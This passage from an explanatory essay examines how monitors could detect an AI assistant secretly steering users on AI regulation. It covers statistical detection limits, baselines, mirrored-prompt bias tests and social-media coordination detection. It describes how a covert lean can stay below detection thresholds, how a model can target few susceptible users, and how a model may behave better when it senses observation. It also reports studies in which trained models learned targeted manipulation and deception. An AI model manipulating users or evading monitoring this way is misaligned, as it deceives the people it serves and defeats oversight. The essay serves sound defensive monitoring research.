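Reversing the same arithmetic gives the largest lean that a model could have without being detected. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations on questions where its answers would split evenly if it had no goal. The standard deviation of the number of answers on one side is 5,000. Particle physicists conventionally wait for a deviation of five sigma (five standard deviations) before claiming a discovery, and chance alone produces one about once in 3.5 million tests. A monitor that tested 10,000 questions every day at this threshold would have about one false alarm a year.

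Five standard deviations are 25,000 conversations, and 80% power takes another 0.84 standard deviations. A lean that tips more than about 29,000 of the 100 million conversations will therefore probably show. That is a lean of 0.03 percentage points. In general, the number of conversations that a model can tip without probable detection is:

*hidden conversations ≈ 5.84 × √(p(1 − p)) × √n*

A model with a hundred times as many conversations can sway only ten times as many without being noticed, so the share it can sway falls to a tenth.

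This would severely limit the deregulating assistant. In a year with two million conversations about AI rules, it could slant about 4,100 of them. If half of those were with people who opposed deregulation, and each was as persuasive as a full conversation in the DeepMind experiments on policy, about 290 people would change their minds.

The limit depends on knowing the baseline exactly. If the honest share could be anywhere between 49.5% and 50.5%, a result of 50.5% is not suspicious, however many conversations are pooled. A lean of half a percentage point can therefore go undetected, which amounts to 500,000 conversations out of 100 million.

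| Conversations | Largest hidden lean, baseline known exactly | Conversations it tips | Further conversations that a half-point uncertainty hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 points | 290 | 50 |
| 1 million | 0.29 points | 2,900 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 0.029 points | 29,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.0029 points | 290,000 | 50 million |

Up to about 340,000 conversations, random variation makes a small lean harder to detect than the half-point uncertainty in the baseline does. Beyond that, the baseline uncertainty is the larger source of error, so effort put into improving the baseline helps more than effort put into collecting more conversations.

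If a monitor estimates the baseline from an equally large random sample of innocent conversations, its error shrinks as both samples grow. With 100 million conversations, this error raises the hidden number only from 29,000 to about 41,000. The half-point error, however, is systematic. It might arise if the baseline came from an older model with slightly different habits, and more conversations with that model would just confirm the wrong figure.

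### The same law for hidden messages

Researchers had already found this square-root limit in steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside something that looks innocent, for example by slightly changing pixels in a photograph. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a short proof for a simplified image of *n* independent black or white pixels. A message changes the colour probabilities of *m* of them, and the detector only counts the white ones.

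The message changes this count by an amount proportional to *m*, while chance changes it by an amount proportional to √*n*. If *m* grows faster than √*n*, a detector can be as accurate as anyone likes, given a large enough image. If *m* grows more slowly, no detector can do much better than guessing once the image is large enough. The same limit applies to the deregulating assistant, with conversations in place of pixels and tipped answers in place of altered pixels.

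Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real methods of hiding messages in digital images against four detection methods, and the results followed the law closely. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar law for radio signals hidden in background noise. To stay hidden, the sender has to lower the power in proportion to 1/√*n* as the transmission gets longer, just as the assistant would have to reduce its lean.

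The assumption about the baseline appears in this field too. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) notes that the law assumes a detector with perfect knowledge of what innocent images look like. The paper proves a parallel result for one formal version of imperfect knowledge. But for radio signals, the law can stop limiting the sender if the listener is unsure of the normal noise level. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan, Zhou and Lau, 2016) reports earlier work which found that the sender can then transmit at a constant rate without detection, so the hidden total grows in proportion to *n*, as in the last column of the table.

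He, Yan, Zhou and Lau object that this earlier analysis assumed the worst possible noise level for the listener, which exaggerates how hard the signal is to detect. The same objection applies to the figure of 500,000 conversations. A monitor that considers 50.5% a possible but unlikely share for an honest AI could treat such a result as weak evidence of manipulation and investigate further.

In steganography, a sender who knows exactly how innocent images are distributed can in theory hide a message without changing that distribution, so that no detector can find it. A model with an influence goal cannot quite do the same, because it exerts influence by changing how often it favours something. It can, however, lean in ways that the monitor doesn't count, such as the order of paragraphs, or lean only with certain people.

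### Many sessions from one user

This arithmetic treats conversations as independent, but sessions with the same user often resemble one another. A lobbyist who asks for arguments against a safety bill every week for twenty weeks gets twenty answers on the same side, and those answers provide less evidence about the model than one answer to each of twenty strangers would.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each user has *m* sessions, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two sessions with the same user (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then:

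*effective number of conversations = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 5 million users with 20 sessions each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The divisor is 4.8, so the conversations carry as much information as about 21 million independent ones. The model could tip about 64,000 conversations, instead of 29,000, before the monitor would probably detect it. Each additional session with the same user adds less information, and at this correlation one user never counts for more than five independent conversations.

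Ignoring the correlation would also make alarms seem more significant than they are. A result that appeared to be five standard deviations would really be about 2.3, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 3.5 million. Keeping one conversation from each user avoids this mistake, but it leaves only 5 million conversations and still requires knowing which ones came from the same person.

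Correlation of this limited kind slows detection but does not change how it scales. In steganography, *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the square root law to images in which each pixel depends on the one before it.

### Steering only a few users

The deregulating assistant might favour looser rules only with officials, or with people who seem easy to persuade. Most of its conversations would then be honest, and pooling them with the biased ones would dilute the evidence.

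Language models can learn to be selective in this way without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement. A description of each user's character contained hints about who was in that group.

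Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still advising everyone else appropriately. It could earn the highest reward only by treating the two groups differently. The result did not depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on such averages to catch this behaviour.

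The experiment is better evidence about selecting targets than about thin manipulation. The users were simulated, the model sought approval rather than a change in opinion, and its replies to susceptible users were blatant enough for another language model to recognise as harmful. Filtering made the behaviour subtler in a different setting, where the model had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. After the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model instead learned to talk users out of booking.

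A pooled monitor needs far more conversations when the assistant leans with only a few of its users. If the deregulating assistant leans by 5 points with 2% of its users, the overall share moves by only 0.1 points, and the monitor needs about 3.1 million conversations per group. If the monitor could identify those users and examine only them, it would need about 1,230 per group.

The monitor usually won't have information about which conversations carry the lean, but it may not need it. Ker describes a similar problem in steganography, where a sender spreads one message over some of the images in a large batch and a detector pools evidence from all of them. The square-root law still holds there under mild conditions. In 2010, however, Ker wrote that nobody yet knew good ways to combine the evidence.

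### Higher criticism

Higher criticism is a statistical method for a closely related problem, in which a few of many measurements may have shifted slightly and nobody knows which. It tests whether the number of significant results is surprising. John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

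Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned the idea into a general test. A monitor could apply it to users. It would give each user a score for how far the model's answers to that user favour looser rules, scaled so that the scores of innocent users have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For any significance level *α*, it would then compute:

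*HC(α) = √n × (share of users significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))*

In Tukey's story this is −0.43, so slightly fewer results were significant than chance would produce. Donoho and Jin compute the value at a range of significance levels and take the largest, because nobody knows in advance which level will show the strongest evidence. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), they simulated how large this maximum gets by chance. In a version that ignores the smallest p-values, it exceeds about 3.3 only 5% of the time, and this limit barely changes with the number of users.

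Whether any test can succeed depends on how rare the steered users are and how far their scores shift. Write the share of steered users as *n* to the power −*β*, and the shift in their scores as √(2*r* ln *n*). Among a million users, a *β* of 1/2 means 1,000 steered users and a *β* of 3/4 means about 32. As *n* grows, detection becomes possible if *r* exceeds a boundary:

*β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4*

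*(1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1*

Every test fails below the boundary, but higher criticism succeeds above it even when *β* and *r* are unknown. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) derives the same boundary by another route. A simple average can work when more than about √*n* users are steered, and looking for single users with extreme scores is enough when very few are. Higher criticism helps most between these two cases.

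Suppose the assistant steers 250 of a million users, and their scores shift by 1.7 standard deviations. The sum of all the scores rises by 425, but chance moves that sum by about 1,000, so the average shifts by only 0.4 of its standard error, which is too little to notice. In this case *β* is 0.60, and the boundary corresponds to a shift of about 1.67 standard deviations. The steered users' shift is just above that, so higher criticism can detect them in principle.

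In practice it would almost certainly fail with a million users. By chance, 1,350 unsteered users, give or take 37, would score above 3, and the steered users would add only 24. Other cut-offs do no better. The boundary describes what happens as the number of users grows without limit, and Donoho and Jin warn that the samples needed close to it can be enormous.

The method does work further from the boundary. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04 standard deviations, and the method's results were clearly separate from its results with no shift. About 233 unshifted scores would exceed 3.5 standard deviations by chance, give or take 15, and the shifted ones add about 72. The average moves by only two standard errors, and a search for single extreme scores would miss the shift more than half the time.

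Higher criticism depends on the extreme scores, so it is very sensitive to mistakes about how innocent users' scores vary. If the true standard deviation of innocent scores were 1.05 instead of 1, nearly 200 extra innocent users would exceed 3.5, far more than the 72 the monitor is meant to detect. Donoho and Jin's review describes the same problem in genetics, where real scores often don't follow the theoretical distribution. They rescale the scores using the observed average and spread. For a monitor, however, subtracting the observed average would also remove any lean that applies to every user.

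Even after rescaling, theoretical calculations can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In a set of leukaemia data, simulations with idealised scores gave a probability of about 0.005% of getting the result by chance. When Donoho and Jin shuffled the real measurements to destroy any signal and repeated the analysis, the probability was about 1%.

A small lean also takes many conversations per user to produce a shift of 1.7 standard deviations. At a lean of 5 points, a user would need nearly 300 conversations about AI rules. With only 20 such conversations, the lean would have to be about 19 points. Higher criticism is therefore better suited to detecting a model that pushes a few people fairly hard than one that pushes them gently.

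For gentle pushes, guessing what the targets have in common is more promising. If the 250 steered users were all officials with 20 conversations each, the monitor could pool their 5,000 conversations. A lean of 5 points would add 250 answers to the favoured side, which is about seven standard deviations, or about three if each official's sessions were as alike as those in the earlier example. Pooling by group would even catch an assistant that kept its overall share at exactly 50% by favouring looser rules with officials and tighter ones with students. But the monitor would have to know who the officials were, or infer it from the conversations.

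## What should the model's answers be compared with?

Ideally, a monitor would compare the suspect model with a copy that lacks its influence goal. Jiang and colleagues could do this because they added the goals themselves. If a deployed model picked up its goal in training, nobody has such a copy. The monitor then has to use a substitute, and every substitute misses some kinds of lean.

The substitute doesn't have to be neutral. Suppose an AI bill is badly drafted, and an honest assistant would favour looser rules in 60 of 100 conversations about it. The deregulating assistant favours them in 65, so its lean is still 5 points. A monitor that used an even split as its baseline would measure that lean as 15 points, and would wrongly measure a 10-point lean in the honest assistant.

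### Another model

The easiest comparison is with the company's previous version of the assistant. If the latest round of training gave the assistant its goal of promoting looser AI rules, its answers about those rules will differ from the previous version's. But if the previous version already had that goal, both versions will favour looser rules equally often, and the comparison won't reveal the bias.

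Honest updates also change a model's answers, often by much more than 5 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on political requests. In the company's app, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of its responses, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic counts this as an improvement, and there is no reason to suspect a hidden goal. Yet a monitor tracking this measure would have recorded a jump of 16 points, which could easily hide a small lean.

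A company can compare a model with its older version more fairly by running the old version on today's questions, because the news and the users change too. It can also save a copy of the model after each stage of training and look for the stage at which its answers began to lean one way. That would give an investigator a specific batch of training data to examine, unless the manipulative goal was there from the start or grew a little at every stage.

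Comparing the model's answers with those of another developer's model could reveal a goal that all of one company's versions share. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so their models may lean the same way. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave a political questionnaire to eight models from two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and found that most of them leaned libertarian-left on average. If the shared text undervalues safety rules, the rival model might favour looser rules in 54 of 100 conversations, and the deregulating assistant's 55 would look almost normal. A rival trained on the assistant's own answers might also have copied its lean.

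Two honest models can also differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Chatterjee tested 300 combinations of settings and found that the language, the answer format and the phrasing of the instructions each significantly affected the position a model took. A monitor should therefore give every model the same questions and instructions, and preferably compare the assistant with several rivals. If the assistant agrees with them about taxes, housing and medicines but differs on AI, a general difference in style probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

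### Mirrored prompts

A tester can also compare two answers from the same model, using requests that differ only in which side they support, so no second model is needed. For example, the tester could ask the deregulating assistant for one letter urging a member of parliament to support a safety-testing bill and another urging the member to oppose it. If the letters against the bill are regularly better, the assistant is treating the sides unequally.

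A request for a summary doesn't take a side that the tester could reverse, so the tester would ask for summaries of two bills, one that tightens the rules and one that loosens them. If the assistant opens both summaries with the bill's costs, it probably just has a habit of putting costs first.

Anthropic uses this method to test its models for political bias. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the two sides got similar depth, engagement and evidence, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Some models ran with their usual system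 prompts and others with none.

The choice of grader matters, especially when the grader comes from the same company as the model it grades. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise reached 85% agreement. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A manipulator could exploit this mistake. If the deregulating assistant, or a closely related model with the same goal, graded the assistant's letters, the grades would be of little use.

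Anthropic has kept using the method, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The July 2026 tests of Opus 5 used the same number of pairs, topics and task types. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 mainly on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 was more likely to write a fuller case for one side or to attach disclaimers to only one of the two answers.

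The deregulating assistant could still score high on this test. The test has 1,350 pairs spread over 150 topics, or about nine per topic. If AI regulation were one of the topics and the assistant failed all nine pairs, its score would fall by only 0.7 points. The score also doesn't show which side got worse answers, so a model that alternates between giving worse answers to the left and to the right could score the same as one that always gives worse answers to the left. A monitor looking for a goal would need many more pairs on the suspected subject and would have to record which side got the worse answers.

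OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer separately. Its test has about 500 questions, with five wordings for each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a good reason. Among older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

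OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. A model with an influence goal could still have a rate this low. Suppose the deregulating assistant's 100 million users each have 50 conversations a year, or 5 billion in total. Two million of these concern AI rules, and the assistant's 5-point lean changes the outcome in 100,000 of them, which is 0.002% of all conversations. Even if a grader recognised every one, the overall rate would still look very low.

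Stricter tests find far more asymmetry. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. A judge compared the two answers side by side, looking for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side's claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% for consistency in rhetoric and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. These models are newer than those Anthropic compared in 2025, and the scale is different, but the gap between these scores and the earlier ones in the nineties suggests that a model's measured even-handedness depends heavily on what the tester counts.

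Any two answers will differ somewhat, so some asymmetry will appear even without bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in political conflicts, allows for this by comparing its main pairs with control pairs. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between main and control pairs. Much of the gap came from the models rejecting a scenario's premise for one country but not the other, which they did in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. For the deregulating assistant, a control could be two letters on the same side of the bill, addressed to different members of parliament. A difference between the letters for and against the bill would suggest bias only if it exceeded the difference between the two control letters.

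### The same question without the user's details

Mirrored prompts written by a tester will miss an assistant that slants its answers only for certain people. To catch that, the monitor can take a question from a real conversation, remove what the user said about themselves, and ask it again. If the assistant listed the costs first for an official drafting a consultation paper but lists the benefits first when the question is anonymous, something about the official changed the answer.

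One option is to delete the details about the user from a question and compare the assistant's answers to the two versions. This comparison misses a slant that applies to everyone, because the assistant will slant the anonymous answer too. It also flags a lot of good advice, because the founder of a small company should hear more about compliance costs than a student does. Deleting details can also make a question vaguer, and the assistant may answer differently for that reason alone.

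Replacing a detail works better than deleting it. Jiang and colleagues replaced customers' personal circumstances, pairing "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more often models exploited each statement when given a goal, then subtracted the increase for the second statement from the increase for the first. For the nine open-source models with an openly stated goal, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, meaning that the goal increased exploitation of ignorance less than exploitation of knowledge.

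A monitor could apply the same subtraction to officials and students:

*extra lean with officials = (suspect's rate − baseline rate, for officials) − (suspect's rate − baseline rate, for students)*

Suppose the assistant favours looser rules in 58% of its answers to officials and 53% of its answers to students, while a baseline model does so in 52% and 51%. The gap between the two groups is 5 points for the assistant and 1 point for the baseline model, so the assistant's extra lean with officials is 4 points. This calculation still needs a baseline model, but a fault in that model cancels out if it shifts both of its rates equally.

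### Facts, votes and experts

All these comparisons use a language model's answers as the standard, so they may miss a bias that every model shares. Checking the answers against an outside source can reveal it. For example, if the assistant tells users that a bill covers small start-ups, a monitor can check the text of the bill.

A tester can compare a model's opinions with the positions of real political actors. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models predict votes on parliamentary motions and compared the results with the recorded votes. They also placed models and parties on the same two-dimensional map, using an expert survey of where the parties stand. Voting records don't change when a developer releases a new model, so a tester can use them to detect a slow drift that comparisons between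 successive versions would miss.

However, the monitor can't tell from votes where an honest model would stand. If the deregulating assistant usually sides with a party that opposes AI rules, it may have a goal, or it may have found that party's arguments convincing. Expert opinion is also an imperfect baseline, because experts may disagree about AI regulation or work for companies that it would affect. A fact-checker could approve every sentence the assistant writes and still miss bias in how it orders the paragraphs of a summary, since there is no correct order to compare with.

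### Where equal treatment is the wrong standard

If a bill's text plainly exempts start-ups, an assistant that presents "both sides" of whether it covers them misleads its users. An honest assistant will look one-sided on such a question, so it will score poorly on a mirrored test that requires equally strong arguments for each side. The deregulating assistant could pass the same test by giving a baseless claim about the bill as much space as a well-supported one.

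Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Someone still has to decide which questions meet those conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI", so developers have commercial and political reasons to look balanced regardless of the evidence.

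Training a model for balance can build factual errors into its answers. Phan and colleagues generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then trained a small model with the highest reward for balance going to answers midway between them. This is a reasonable compromise on questions of values, but if one of the two answers is factually wrong, the midpoint will be partly wrong too, and making that answer more extreme will move the midpoint.

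The tests of Opus 5 include a small example of neutrality at the expense of evidence. The model read that a family on welfare had skipped a parent–teacher conference while a well-off family attended. Asked which family ignored their children's education, it replied that this could not be determined. The test counts the welfare family as the correct answer, and Anthropic describes the reply as a case of the model declining to confirm a stereotype. (One missed meeting is thin evidence of ignoring a child's education, so the reply is arguably defensible, but the model was slightly more likely to answer this way when the truth matched a stereotype than when it contradicted one.)

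A monitor can check factual claims against documents and use mirrored prompts to check the choices that facts don't settle, such as tone, order and the number of caveats. These categories overlap, since deciding to mention a fact is also a choice of emphasis.

### From a lean to a goal

If a monitor with a good baseline correctly finds that the assistant leans towards looser AI rules, the assistant might be pursuing a goal, showing a bias left by training, or flattering its users. The monitor can't tell which from a single answer. Phan and colleagues found that frontier models' ordinary answers to charged political questions were often indistinguishable from those of a model told to seem neutral while covertly steering the user.

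Goal-like behaviour is also easy to find in models that nobody suspects of having a goal. Srivastav and colleagues asked three publicly available models five suggestive questions for each of their ten kinds of hidden intention, and every model gave at least one answer of the kind they were looking for. They note that training can produce such behaviour by accident, or an attacker can plant it.

The operator's instructions are the easiest cause to rule out, because the investigator can remove the system prompt and repeat the questions. If the lean disappears, it probably came from the prompt; otherwise it probably came from training.

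A goal should then bias the assistant's answers on different subjects towards the same end. Besides favouring looser testing rules, the deregulating assistant might play down AI companies' liability, support planning permission for data centres and doubt the need to protect whistleblowers at AI laboratories. But a generally pro-business outlook learned from its training text would also produce all four biases, without any such goal.

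To tell these models apart, the investigator needs subjects on which their answers should differ. A model with a general pro-business bias should also favour looser rules for food and aviation, whereas one biased only towards AI deregulation need not. A model biased against all government intervention should oppose public subsidies for AI companies, while the one biased towards AI deregulation might support them. Finding a bias limited to AI makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because such a bias could come from training text written largely by people who work in AI.

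The investigator also has to name the suspected goal before looking at the results. If a model with no goal leans randomly one way or the other on each of ten subjects, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that it will match one particular goal on all ten. If the investigator would have accepted any of 100 goals with different patterns, the chance that one of them matches is almost 10%. An investigator who finds a goal only after looking at the results can avoid this problem by testing that goal on new subjects.

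A second clue would be that the model leans more strongly when the user has influence. The main rival explanation is flattery, because officials who ask about AI rules may already want to loosen them, and the model may be agreeing with them. To test this, the investigator can vary the user's job and opinion separately while keeping the question fixed. The invented figures below show the share of answers that favour looser rules, which would be 50% for an honest assistant.

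| User | Pursued goal | Trained-in bias | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who wants tighter rules | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Official who wants looser rules | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Student who wants tighter rules | 52% | 55% | 40% |
| Student who wants looser rules | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The goal-directed assistant concentrates on officials it has yet to win over, the biased one treats everybody alike, and the flatterer leans toward each user's own view. Without this breakdown, the flatterer could be mistaken for either of the others. If three quarters of the people who ask about AI rules want looser ones, it will favour the looser side in 55% of its answers, the same as the deregulating assistant. A model may also flatter one side more than the other, which would make it lean overall even if its users were evenly divided. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled its models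 away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

The assistant could also lean more with officials for an innocent reason. It may give them more technical answers, and technical answers about a bill may focus on compliance. To test this, the investigator could compare its answers to a serving official with its answers to a retired one who has the same expertise but no longer makes decisions. If the lean is stronger with the serving official, expertise can't explain the difference.

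The third clue is a lean that shrinks when the model seems to be under observation. Tests are often easy to recognise, and a model that is hiding something has a reason to behave well in them. Anthropic looked for a related effect in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. As thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. That increase also has an innocent explanation. The model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and if so, it would do the same with real users.

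Training can also make a model behave differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic published its paired prompts, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used the same categories and task types to generate 3,240 new pairs for training. That experiment trained a model on answers labelled with their editorial perspective, on the hypothesis that the label "UNBIASED" would later make it more even-handed. A model trained this way might be more balanced whenever it notices signs of oversight simply because its developers taught it to be.

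To distinguish general caution from concealment, the investigator can take real conversations and change only the signs of observation, such as a line stating that auditors will read the answers. General caution should make the assistant more balanced on every subject, whichever side it leans toward. Concealment should mainly remove its bias about AI rules and leave an unrelated bias, such as one about taxes, unchanged. Finding no change would prove little, because a 5-point bias is already hard to see and the assistant may not need to hide it from an auditor.

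None of these clues is strong enough alone. Suppose the investigator starts with a 1% chance that the model has a goal, finds all three clues, and judges each four times as likely if the model has a goal as if it doesn't. If the clues are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 64 and the chance becomes about 39%. That would justify delaying a release or examining the training data, but it is far from proof.

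The company could also train the assistant to stop putting costs first, then check whether the bias reappears in another form. A model with a goal might start choosing examples that favour the same side, or leave out a bill's benefits. But such a shift would be only another clue, because a correction that fixes one symptom can leave or create another without any goal behind it. Phan and colleagues found that training for balanced rhetoric alone pushed a model into hedging and refusing, while training for helpfulness alone left its covert bias in place.

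## What can be learned from catching coordinated accounts on social media?

Social media companies catch hidden campaigns by looking for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would, even when every post looks harmless. The central inference is that such accounts share a controller. A monitor for an AI model can use parts of this method, but not that inference, because one model writes all of an assistant's answers and they would resemble one another even if the model had no goal of influencing users.

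### Why platforms judge behaviour

In the year to October 2019, Facebook took down more than 50 covert networks. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) explains that the company looked for more than false posts because most of what these campaigns share isn't provably false, and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters had posted it. The campaigns deceive people about who is behind the posts or how popular the posts are.

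Suppose an account with the name and photograph of a retired teacher complains that taxes are too high. The complaint is an ordinary opinion if a retired teacher runs the account. But if one office runs it along with fifty others, the office is misleading readers about who holds the opinion and how many people share it, even though the words are the same.

Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defines *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts central to the operation. *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of Meta (formerly Facebook), covers sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators take active steps to avoid detection or look authentic. Its definition no longer mentions public debate.

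Under either definition, an investigator can act without deciding whether a post is true or fair. This matters because the same post can come from a campaign or a sincere user. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* gives two examples from Facebook: campaigns recycle real posts to build an audience, and real people unknowingly share memes that a campaign made.

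### How a similarity network works

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general detection method that needs no labelled examples of past campaigns. They assume that real users act fairly independently, so accounts that behave surprisingly alike are probably coordinating.

An investigator starts with a guess about how the campaign works and chooses a kind of trace to compare across accounts. If the campaign promotes a website, the traces could be the links that accounts share. Hashtags, images, account names and posting times are other options. The investigator drops accounts that left too few traces to compare, then connects each remaining account to its traces.

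Two accounts that mention the same celebrity aren't suspicious, so popular traces should count for less. A common way to arrange this is:

*weight of a trace = log₁₀(all accounts / accounts that left the trace)*

Suppose the data cover 1,000 accounts. Four of them, A, B, C and D, each made three posts:

| Trace | Accounts that posted it | Weight | Posted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral video | 500 | 0.3 | A, B, C and D |
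| Popular song | 500 | 0.3 | C and D |
| Obscure article | 10 | 2 | A and B |
| A hashtag, different for each account | 100 per hashtag | 1 | A, B, C and D |

A and B have two of their three posts in common, and so do C and D. Without weights, the two pairs look equally suspicious. With weights, the investigator can compare them using cosine similarity, which is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts with identical traces. When each account leaves each trace only once, it is:

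*similarity = sum of squared weights of shared traces / √(sum for all traces of one account × sum for all traces of the other)*

The traces that A and B share add up to 0.09 + 4 = 4.09, and each account's own total is 5.09, so their similarity is 4.09 / 5.09, or 0.80. The similarity of C and D is 0.18 / 1.18, or 0.15. Every other pair shares only the viral video and has a similarity of about 0.04.

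The investigator then discards the weak ties and groups the accounts that are still connected. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B form a group, while C and D drop out. If a fifth account had a strong tie to B, it would join the group even if it had nothing in common with A.

The weights reflect how easily a match could arise by chance. If accounts posted independently, two random accounts would have a one in four chance of both posting the viral video, and a one in 10,000 chance of both posting the obscure article. Sharing one rare item is still weak evidence of coordination, because the ten accounts that posted the article make up 45 pairs, and their owners may simply read the same blog. In two of their studies, Pacheco and colleagues required at least five images or ten retweets per account, and kept only the strongest 1% or 0.5% of ties.

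They left a formal comparison with chance for later work. This would mean shuffling which accounts left which traces, recomputing the similarities, and repeating this many times. If a real pair is more alike than nearly all of the shuffled pairs, chance is a poor explanation for their similarity.

### What the method found, and whom it wrongly flagged

Pacheco and colleagues studied tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They reduced each image to a summary of its colours, so that a copy with slightly different brightness or cropping would usually still match. The accounts with the strongest ties formed three groups, with 315 accounts in total. One group supported the protests and two opposed them. In another study, they compared retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war, and again found groups on both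 sides.

A search for automated accounts would have missed many coordinated accounts. Pacheco and colleagues could run a bot detector on the accounts in three of their five studies, and in two of those, it rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

Finding that accounts are coordinated doesn't show whether they are deceptive. In a study of the 2018 American midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever someone died from gun violence, the app tweeted to President Trump on its users' behalf, in varied wording. These accounts were coordinated, but their owners had apparently signed up to take part in a protest.

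Activists and fans regularly coordinate their posts. The researcher Shannon McGregor has called it routine for political campaigns to enlist supporters in coordinated posting, Columbia Journalism Review reports. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats disclosure as a separate question from coordination. Openly partisan advocacy can distort an online debate, but the paper usually doesn't count it as strategic misrepresentation, because readers can see that it is advocacy.

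Outside researchers often can't tell whether coordinated accounts are authentic. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts from the 2019 British general election only as coordinated, because the data didn't show whether they were fake. These accounts had little influence on how posts spread. But in a separate collection of state-backed campaigns, some networks were about as well placed to spread messages as the most central accounts, or better. Finding a coordinated group is therefore weak evidence of how much it achieved.

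### What happens when AI writes the posts

Copied text, shared links and simultaneous posting are useful signs of coordination because a campaign with few staff can hardly avoid them. A language model makes them much easier to avoid by writing a new version of the message for every account.

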